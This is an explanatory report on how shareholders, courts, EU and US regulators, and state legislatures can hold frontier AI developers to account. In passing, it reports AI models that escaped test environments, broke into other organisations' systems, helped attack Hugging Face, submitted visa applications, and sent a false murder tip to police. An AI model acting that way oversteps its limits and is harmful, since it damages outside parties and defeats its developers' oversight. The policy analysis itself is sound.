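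| Electing directors | Holders of voting shares | Usually once a year | Binding |
| Filing a proposal | Holders of $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one | About 6 to 18 months to a vote | Normally advisory |
| Suing on the company's behalf | In Delaware, usually any shareholder; in Texas, a company may require up to 3% | Usually years | Binding, but any money goes to the company |
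| Suing over misleading disclosure | People who traded at a price the falsehood distorted | Usually years | Binding, usually as damages or a settlement |
| Selling | Any holder of listed shares | Immediate | No order to the company |

### Electing directors

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own about 6% of Alphabet's shares but hold 52.7% of the votes. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, while other investors' shares carry one vote or none. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board expects a sitting director who fails to win a majority to offer to resign, but it may refuse the resignation. Anyone who wants to run a rival candidate in June 2027 must give notice between February 5 and March 7.

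Meta also has shares with ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them. In May 2026 John Elkann, a Meta director who had missed more meetings than most, won 82.7% of the vote and kept his seat. The blogger corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, removed Zuckerberg's votes and found that only 44.6% of the rest supported Elkann.

Elon Musk's position is even stronger at SpaceX, where he holds 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026), and only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him. Pension fund overseers pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself. Most directors at Alphabet and Meta are formally independent, but SpaceX does not need an independent majority on its board because it has claimed controlled-company status.

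### Counting the outsiders' votes

Founders' votes hide what other shareholders think, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose insiders cast a share *c* of the votes, all against a proposal, and the proposal receives a share *f* of the total. All of that support came from outsiders, who cast 1 − *c* of the votes, so the share of outsiders' votes in favour is *f*/(1 − *c*).

Alphabet's directors and officers hold 54.3% of the voting power, but they cast about 62.3% of the votes on the 2026 proposals because some other shareholders did not vote. A request for a report on the data Alphabet uses for AI won 12.2% of the votes, or about 32% of those cast by other shareholders (0.122/(1 − 0.623)). Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of Meta's voting power, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), and that amounted to 68.8% of the votes cast.

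The table applies this method to vote totals from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, and from Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

| Company | Proposal | All votes | Outsiders (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on data used for AI | 12.2% | 32% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 25% |
| Alphabet | Add AI to the audit committee's duties | 3.7% | 10% |
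| Alphabet | One vote per share | 31.1% | 82% |
| Meta | Report on data used for AI | 10.1% | 33% |
| Meta | Assess AI chatbots' effect on data protection | 6.6% | 21% |
| Meta | One vote per share | 26.4% | 85% |

Estimates of outside support depend on who counts as an insider. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts every Class B share as insider-held and puts outside support for the AI data report at 38%. By either estimate, the AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. But the founders' votes did defeat the proposals for equal voting rights, which outsiders supported overwhelmingly.

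Founder control may also have decided an earlier vote on AI. The Illinois State Treasurer's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) estimates that most of Meta's ordinary shares backed a 2024 proposal for a report on misinformation from generative AI. The estimate assumes that Zuckerberg voted as management recommended. The proposal failed, as did one that year for a report on child safety. Meta could confirm or refute the estimate by publishing results for each class of share. The Treasurer proposed this in 2026, but that proposal also failed.

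These AI proposals would not have delayed a model even if they had passed, because they asked for reports and changes to oversight. Shareholder proposals are not normally binding, though companies can feel pressure to take them seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*). Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the proposal on the audit committee's duties. The new committee may have been a concession to critics, but there is no evidence that the proposal led to it, and it met only once that year.

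Proposals are also slow. Alphabet must receive them by December 25, 2026, for its June 2027 meeting. If one of its models caused serious harm in January 2027, a proposal about it would normally have to wait until June 2028. A report due within a year of the vote might not appear until mid-2029. A shareholder could get a vote in 2027 by using the separate notice period in February and March, but would normally have to pay to canvass the other shareholders.

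Founders' votes also make it harder to bring a proposal back. A company may leave a repeat proposal off the ballot if it last won less than 5% of the vote after one attempt, 15% after two or 25% after three. At Alphabet, a proposal that the insiders oppose needs support from about 40% of outsiders to reach 15%, and about two-thirds to reach 25%. The AI data proposal won about 12% in both 2025 and 2026, so Alphabet could probably leave it out in 2027.

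### The rule on proposals may disappear

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has required companies to include eligible shareholder proposals in their voting materials since 1942. In November 2025 its staff largely stopped ruling on whether a company could leave a proposal out, and in August 2026 they stopped responding to requests for a ruling at all. Companies now make that decision themselves, and a shareholder who disagrees may have to sue.

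On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in their voting materials. State law and each company's own rules would then decide whether it had to include a proposal. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains that if neither required this, shareholders would generally have to send out their own voting materials. Even then, management could vote against the proposal on behalf of shareholders who had returned the company's voting form, unless they had ticked a box to prevent it. The SEC also wants to abolish the type of notice with which the Illinois treasurer lobbied other Meta shareholders.

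The SEC's main argument for repeal is that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) notes that, if so, the rule has presumably exceeded that authority for decades, and predicts a court challenge if the SEC goes ahead. As of late November, the repeal was still a proposal.

The SEC also argues that proposals cost companies money and rarely win a majority. The point about majorities is weak at a company that a founder controls, where a proposal can win the support of more than 80% of outside shareholders and still fail. It is stronger against the recent AI proposals, which most outside shareholders rejected. But some proposals succeed without a vote, because companies make concessions to get them withdrawn. Repealing the rule would remove much of the leverage shareholders have to win those concessions.

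Texas has already gone further with a 2025 law that lets companies accept proposals only from shareholders who have held at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for six months, and who canvass the holders of 67% of the voting power. At SpaceX, a shareholder could meet the 67% requirement by canvassing Musk, the controlling shareholder, but the proposal would fail without his support. *The Three Layer Cake*, by Cape Fear Advisors, slightly overstates the obstacle when it calls that threshold mathematically out of reach for anyone but him.

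### Suing the directors

When directors harm a company, the right to sue them belongs to the company, whose board is unlikely to use it. The law therefore lets shareholders bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. They must usually ask the board to sue first, or persuade a court that the directors could not judge the request impartially.

The derivative suit that best fits a dangerous AI model is a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 Delaware case, which alleges that directors failed to oversee the business. Shareholders must show either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or that they knew of warning signs and consciously ignored them. Poor judgement is not enough. The Caremark court called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

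One of the rare claims to get past the first stage concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019, and the parties settled the next year for $60 million.

An AI company can avoid Blue Bell's mistake by giving a committee responsibility for safety and keeping minutes of its meetings. Alphabet and Meta already assign AI risks to board committees. Shareholders would then need evidence that the directors themselves knew of a danger, since a warning known only to engineers would not be enough. Courts are much more willing to find bad faith when directors ignore breaches of the law than when they take business risks, so new AI statutes could make shareholders' claims somewhat easier to bring.

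In March 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. They can now usually see formal documents such as minutes and board papers, but not executives' emails. The same amendments made it easier for controlling shareholders to protect their own deals from challenge.

Texas lets companies exclude most derivative plaintiffs. SpaceX requires a shareholder to own 3% of its stock before suing. At the $1.25 trillion valuation used in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*, that stake is worth about $37 billion, which hardly anyone except Musk could afford.

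### Enforcing a public benefit

To sue over how a public benefit corporation balances profit against its mission, shareholders must own 2% of its shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. Anthropic is now listed, so $2 million is enough, and shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it. A 2% stake would be worth $30 billion at the company's valuation of about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI is still unlisted, so its shareholders need the full 2%, which was worth about $17 billion at its March valuation.

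Anthropic's listing therefore extended the right to sue from a few very large investors to many funds and some individuals. A charity worried about AI could buy enough stock to qualify, but it would probably lose because the law strongly protects directors' balancing decisions. Showing that the directors own shares would not be enough to overcome that protection, since under the statute share ownership alone does not create a conflict of interest.

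Members of the public cannot sue, because the directors owe them no such duty. If anyone could sue a company whose purpose is to benefit humanity, it could in practice face lawsuits over opposite decisions. A patient might sue because it withheld a model that could have helped to find a drug, while the victim of a cyberattack might sue because it released the same model. But the limit excludes the people with the best reason to complain, and leaves enforcement to investors whose returns may depend on the model's release.

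### What a listing makes public

A US-listed company must publish audited accounts and disclose the main risks to its business, its leaders' pay and its dealings with those leaders. It must also report certain major events within four business days. Investors can therefore see that Alphabet charged a company linked to Brin about $8.4 million for hangar space between January 2025 and March 2026. No equivalent rule requires Alphabet to explain why it approved a model for internal use.

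Much of this disclosure depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. A dangerous training run might count as important if it exposed the company to lawsuits or lost sales. If most of the harm would fall on other people, the company might have little to disclose.

Investors can sue over false or misleading statements. In most cases they must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. It is easier to sue over a false statement in the prospectus for a listing, because buyers don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. These rules give a company good reason not to exaggerate its safety testing, but they don't stop it from releasing a dangerous model if it describes the danger accurately.

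SpaceX has also weakened this tool. Its rules include compulsory arbitration in some cases and a ban on class actions, in which many investors sue together (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). A small investor is unlikely to sue alone, because the legal fees could easily exceed the loss. A 2025 amendment to Delaware's corporate law appears to rule out compulsory arbitration of such claims, which would protect shareholders at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic.

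Bruce Herbert, who runs an investment firm in Seattle, told Sen, Kerber and McGee that SpaceX's structure "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously".

### Do investors press for speed?

A dissatisfied shareholder can sell, but another investor buys the shares and the company loses no money. Heavy selling lowers the share price, which matters most to a company that needs to raise more capital. Alphabet does not need to, because its business generated $164.7 billion in cash in 2025, more than the $91.4 billion it spent on data centres and other capital projects. That spending was 74% higher than the year before. Anthropic is more exposed to a fall in its share price because of its computing commitments.

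Company leaders also have personal reasons to keep the share price rising. In March 2026 Alphabet gave its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a stock award with a target value of $126 million. The award depends on how Alphabet's shareholder returns compare with those of other large companies. In 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, investors pressed it to bring him back.

This is good evidence that speed brings financial rewards, but weaker evidence that shareholders demand it. Where founders control the votes, investors cannot force them to speed up or slow down. Meta's board defends its share structure by saying it lets management focus on the long term. Zuckerberg could therefore delay a model without fear of losing his job, so pressure from investors would be a poor justification for not delaying it.

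Investors have sometimes raised a public concern before governments acted. The Illinois treasurer's estimate implies that most of Meta's outside shareholders wanted a report on child safety in May 2024. That November, Australia's parliament voted to ban under-16s from social media. By 2026, when Meta received another shareholder proposal, this one to study linking executives' pay to child safety, regulators had more power to punish the company. The proposal, published in PRI's *Incorporate Child Safety in Senior Executive Compensation Program at Meta*, cites European fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

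Only about 11% of outsiders supported the pay proposal, so their concern did not lead them to support every remedy. The proposal's supporters also argued that it would raise Meta's long-term value. Shareholders have a financial reason to object to harm when they expect it to lead to fines, lawsuits or lost customers, but much less reason when the victims cannot make the company pay.

### One vote per share and one vote per person

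Equal voting rights would make Alphabet and Meta much more accountable to investors. If each of Alphabet's voting shares carried one vote, Page and Brin's combined share of the vote would fall from 52.7% to about 11%. Under the same rule at Meta, Zuckerberg's would fall from 61% to about 14%. Other investors could then replace the board, and a chief executive who ignored them might lose the job.

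Much of that power would go to large fund managers. BlackRock's share of Alphabet's votes would roughly double to 5.4%, although it invests mostly other people's money. Voting power would still depend on wealth, so an investor with $1 million of voting stock would have as many votes as a thousand people with $1,000 each. A hospital whose records an AI agent had stolen would have no vote unless it owned shares.

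## What regulators can order in the EU and the United States

A regulator can act for people who own no shares in an AI company. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power since August 2, 2026 to demand documents from frontier developers, test their models, restrict the sale of those models and fine the developers. The United States has no federal regulator that licenses frontier models. The Trump administration relies mainly on what companies agree to do, although in October 2026 it told them that reporting security incidents was "not optional".

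### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is an EU law from 2024 that covers many uses of AI. Its rules on general-purpose models apply to "providers", the companies that develop such models and place them on the EU market. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents, protect their models from theft and deal with what the Act calls systemic risk. This risk includes chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

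A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it but Meta has not. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories but can show compliance another way.

### A case from first request to appeal

A full case against a developer could have five steps. The Act sets no overall timetable, so the times below are estimates.

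| Step | Legal test | What the Commission or court can do | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Weeks to about three months |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Test the model, with outside experts if necessary | Probably months |
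| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Probably weeks to months |
| Fine (Article 101) | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | One to three years |
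| Appeal | The company challenges the decision in the EU's courts | Annul the decision, or cancel, reduce or increase the fine | Usually years |

An information request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq. A company that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that neglects safety. That maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

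The Commission can now insist on access to a model to evaluate it, which it could not do in the spring. In May it had met with Anthropic four or five times about the company's Mythos model and still had no access to it, though OpenAI had offered access to one of its own models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The law firm CMS reported that, under a draft of the detailed rules, a company might have to open up its source code, hosting infrastructure and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The final rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

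Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to withdraw or recall a model from the European market. The Act describes these measures as requests, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one. It can also accept a company's commitments, make them binding and close the matter. A recall could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded, and a company could comply with a withdrawal request by leaving Europe and still sell the model elsewhere.

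Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and consider the reply. A case against Google under another EU technology law, the Digital Markets Act, gives a rough idea of how long proceedings take. The Commission opened its investigation in March 2024, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it imposed fines totalling €890 million in July 2026, 28 months later. At that pace, proceedings opened in January 2027 would end in May 2029.

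A dangerous model could stay on sale for all that time unless the Commission used Article 93 earlier or imposed a temporary measure. The draft of the detailed rules explicitly allowed such measures and let the Commission gather information before opening formal proceedings, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. An early temporary restriction would do the public much more good than a large fine two years later.

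The technology trade association CCIA Europe objected to other parts of the draft. Its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) argued that the Commission would have too much freedom to decide which secrets outsiders could see in a case file. The association asked for access on a need-to-know basis and more time to object to disclosure. Its concern is reasonable for model weights, which a rival or a hostile state could use directly, but it is a weaker reason for keeping test results from the public.

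### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests on August 29, 27 days after its powers began. On September 1 it confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but didn't name them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China.

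The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments since. It received their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

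On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources and reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had taken the first of the five steps and was apparently preparing a case, but it had not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these rules.

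Staffing may explain some of this. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares. If about ten companies make the most advanced models, the two teams have roughly seven people per company, and they also have other work. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, since a thorough evaluation of one such model could occupy much of the safety team.

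The office can get help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The panel can also formally warn the office about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation. The Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself, etailment reports.

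Hostility from the US government may matter as much as staffing. After the Google fines, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Commissioners who expect tariffs in return may hesitate to restrict an American model, even if the legal test is clear.

### Models that a company keeps to itself

The AI Office's authority is least certain over internal deployment. Recital 97, a passage that helps courts interpret the AI Act, excludes models used before they reach the market "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities", as quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024). Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this leaves a structural gap. The duties to test models and report incidents depend on a company placing a model on the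 market, but the models that escaped were in internal tests.

Some duties clearly begin before release if a company plans to sell the model. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the computing threshold, which it may know before training ends. Under Article 55, it must also assess systemic risks from the model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

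It is harder to say whether the Act covers a model that the company never plans to sell. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may. This matters because, by OpenAI's account, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. The research exemption applies only to models whose "sole purpose" is research, and a company that uses a model to write the software behind its products, or to guard its network, is arguably doing more than research. Recital 97 exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to a product or service for other people and do not affect anyone's rights.

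A Commission official has taken a position between the two. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to the first court fights. The reading is weak because, if a company had no duty to assess a model's risks while testing it, it is hard to see what duty it had breached when the model escaped. Bloomberg's sources suggest a better theory, that the escapes show a failure to assess risks during internal research, but this works only if the duty already applied at that stage.

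The Commission may be able to avoid the question in OpenAI's case. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the models that broke out included Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. The Commission could argue that OpenAI had failed to manage the risks of a model it was already selling. That would leave the question open for the internal research model and the next one like it.

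In October Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company could follow this advice and still use the model internally, where the Act may not apply.

### Thirty days of voluntary review in Washington

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses a classified test of models' cyber skills to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Those partners get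 the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure, so public release may come later still.

A draft in May would have allowed 90 days for the review, while some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final order also rules out reading it as authority for any compulsory licence or advance approval. If officials found something alarming on day 29, they could ask the developer to wait, but the order would give them no power to require it.

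Some lawyers and critics expect the arrangement to be less voluntary than it looks. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it "voluntary in form" but stresses the institutions it creates, including a government-managed review window. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market research institute, called the plan a "de facto licensing regime". Federal agencies might well be less willing to buy from a company that declined a review its rivals had accepted. But that pressure is commercial, and it would have the least effect on a company that sells little to the government.

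Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House on August 4, and the companies agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it, so public knowledge of it comes largely from unnamed people, some of whom spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, although U.S. officials worry most about Chinese models of that kind.

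Nolan also reports that the government would hold models in high-security environments during the review, and that employees would have limited access to them. If "employees" means the developer's own staff, the American review would restrain internal deployment more directly than the EU now does. But the review would still come late, because officials reportedly asked for models that were almost ready to launch, and by then a company may have used the model internally for months.

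There is a good case for keeping the NSA's test secret, because publishing it would show attackers what the government fears and let developers train their models to pass. That case does not justify hiding who conducts the review, which companies qualify as trusted partners, or what follows a bad result. Smaller laboratories fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the companies that were involved. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, wants this work in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

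### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies on September 29. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the companies' signers as Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

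The one-page text promises four layers of control. The companies will monitor their models during training and deployment, partly to stop them from hacking other systems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that an internal team will check whether the monitoring works and fix any problems. An outside auditor will assess whether the models behave as intended, and each company's board will review the results.

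Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it appears to have no legal force. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) notes a vague reference to future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

Outside auditors are the most useful part, provided they are independent and can publish what they find. The promised board review adds less because its results go to people who already had authority over the company. At Meta, the board also depends on Zuckerberg.

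The accord might still have an indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises. A company that advertised outside audits but never held them could face a similar case. But the accord's wording is so general that a company could meet its terms with very weak audits, and no law requires the FTC to bring a case.

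### Which law makes incident reports compulsory?

On October 4, 2026, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the chairman of the FTC is a member. The force has until February 1, 2027, to make recommendations. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said "we still do not know what authority this new role will have", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

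Within weeks, the force was claiming considerable authority. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted visa applications through a State Department website and sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police, the force said companies must report security incidents and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said, which VandeHei and Allen contrast with the voluntary system Trump had endorsed weeks earlier. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI*, the force added that it would not tolerate late reports but named no penalty for them.

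Published accounts of the statement do not identify a law that requires such reports, and the obvious candidates fit poorly.

- The June order tells prosecutors to give priority to existing computer-crime laws. Those laws punish unauthorised access but don't require anyone to report it, and prosecutors would usually have to prove that somebody at the company intended the access.
- California's SB 53 requires incident reports, but to the state.
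- Securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about events that matter to them, which a false tip to the police might not.
- The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report on large training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Congress also has to renew the law periodically.

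The Defense Production Act is the most plausible basis for a general federal duty, but the administration would have to invoke it. Clayton's remarks suggest that no such duty exists yet. In an October 17 interview, he said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", but the task force was still considering reporting rules, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

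The demand may work anyway. Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies and fix their systems, and a company that hopes for federal contracts has good reason to comply. After the incident, Scott Kupor, the task force's vice-chair, could also point to product-liability law, as he did in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But liability depends on someone discovering the harm and suing, so it can't replace a duty to report. In November the Justice Department set up its own AI task force to target fraudsters, criminal gangs and foreign states, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It mainly targets people who misuse AI, rather than laboratories that lose control of a model by accident.

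### How the arrangements compare

In law, only the EU's arrangement meets all of Mark Bovens's conditions for accountability.

| Arrangement | Who informs whom | Who can question the company | Consequence | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers must inform the AI Office | The AI Office and its experts | Market restrictions and fines | That requests went out, but not the replies |
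| June 2026 order | Developers may inform federal officials | The NSA and other agencies | None in the order | The order, but not the framework or the results |
| White House Accord | Staff and auditors inform the company | The company's own board | Whatever the board decides | A one-page text |
| Incident-notification demand | Developers inform the government and those affected | The Super Intelligence Force | No stated penalty | The demand, and whatever companies publish |

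The AI Office is also indirectly accountable to voters, because it belongs to the Commission, which the European Parliament can force to resign. The Super Intelligence Force is accountable more directly, through an elected president, but voters cannot judge how well it supervises companies if the framework and the results stay secret. Political donations also complicate this accountability. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation doesn't prove that the administration treated OpenAI leniently, but a supervisor with published rules would be easier to trust.

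### What voluntary arrangements do well

The usual argument for voluntary arrangements is that they can be set up quickly. Officials had a framework ready about two months after the June order, whereas the EU waited two years between adopting the AI Act and enforcing its rules on these models. Another argument is that they can use expertise the government already has. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than a new civilian agency could learn in a year, and it can compare a model's abilities with classified information that no regulator in Brussels will see.

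Companies may also be more candid with officials who cannot punish them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents in July, before the public knew and before the Commission could fine them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In the spring, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos directly while the Commission was still holding meetings about it. The institute cannot compel anyone, which may be part of the reason it was given access.

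These are good reasons to have voluntary arrangements, but not to rely on them alone. A company is most likely to withhold a model when it has something to hide or when a delay would hurt it most. Officials who depend on its goodwill for access to the next model also have a reason to keep their criticism mild. The two companies' disclosures in July are weaker evidence of frankness than they seem, because both knew the Commission's powers would begin within days.

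Regulators can also compel companies quickly. The EU law took years to make, but the Commission sent binding requests less than a month after gaining its powers. The American review could be as quick and more useful if officials could extend the 30-day period when they found a serious danger. The June order cannot authorize such extensions, so Congress would have to.

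## How legislatures have acted, and how long it took

The US Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so the federal government still depends on the companies' cooperation. The European Union, California and New York have legislated. Each took almost two years or more to go from a first proposal to a duty that a regulator could enforce.

| | EU AI Act (model rules) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
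|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | April 2021 | February 2024, as SB 1047 | March 2025 |
| Final approval | May 2024 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Duties begin | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Proposal to enforceable duty | 5 years 3 months | 1 year 11 months | 1 year 10 months |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
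| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### The EU: rewriting a law during negotiations

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring and policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the EU "scrambled" to make the draft cover generative AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts it. The European Parliament added rules for the underlying models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups. In December, negotiators settled on light duties for every developer and heavier ones for the most capable models.

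The Act gave companies a year to prepare for the model rules and a second year before the Commission could fine them. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers that sign the code of practice must send the AI Office a safety framework, but may publish only a summary. EU whistleblower law protects employees who report breaches of the Act. Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable and whether to release a model, although the AI Office can restrict the model after release. The office has demanded information but has not announced a fine under the model rules.

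The timetable changed after adoption. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, moved the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The dates for frontier models stayed the same.

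### California: a veto, then a narrower law

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and the attorney general could have sued if a model caused harm. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, objected that developers of a general-purpose technology could not know what the law required of them (Myrow, 2024, *California could be the first state to require standards*). Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, and Elon Musk defended it.

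Ng had a point, because a developer cannot foresee everything customers will do with a model. But courts apply standards of reasonable care to many other products whose makers cannot foresee every misuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, mainly because it applied to models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year later. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state bills shifted from liability towards transparency after SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries of those assessments to the state. The law protects employees responsible for safety who report serious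 dangers.

SB 53 makes companies' promises legally binding, but the companies still write those promises themselves. A developer could set a high threshold for danger, follow its own framework and still release a model that most people would consider reckless. The fines are also much smaller than those in SB 1047, which could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the maximum would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

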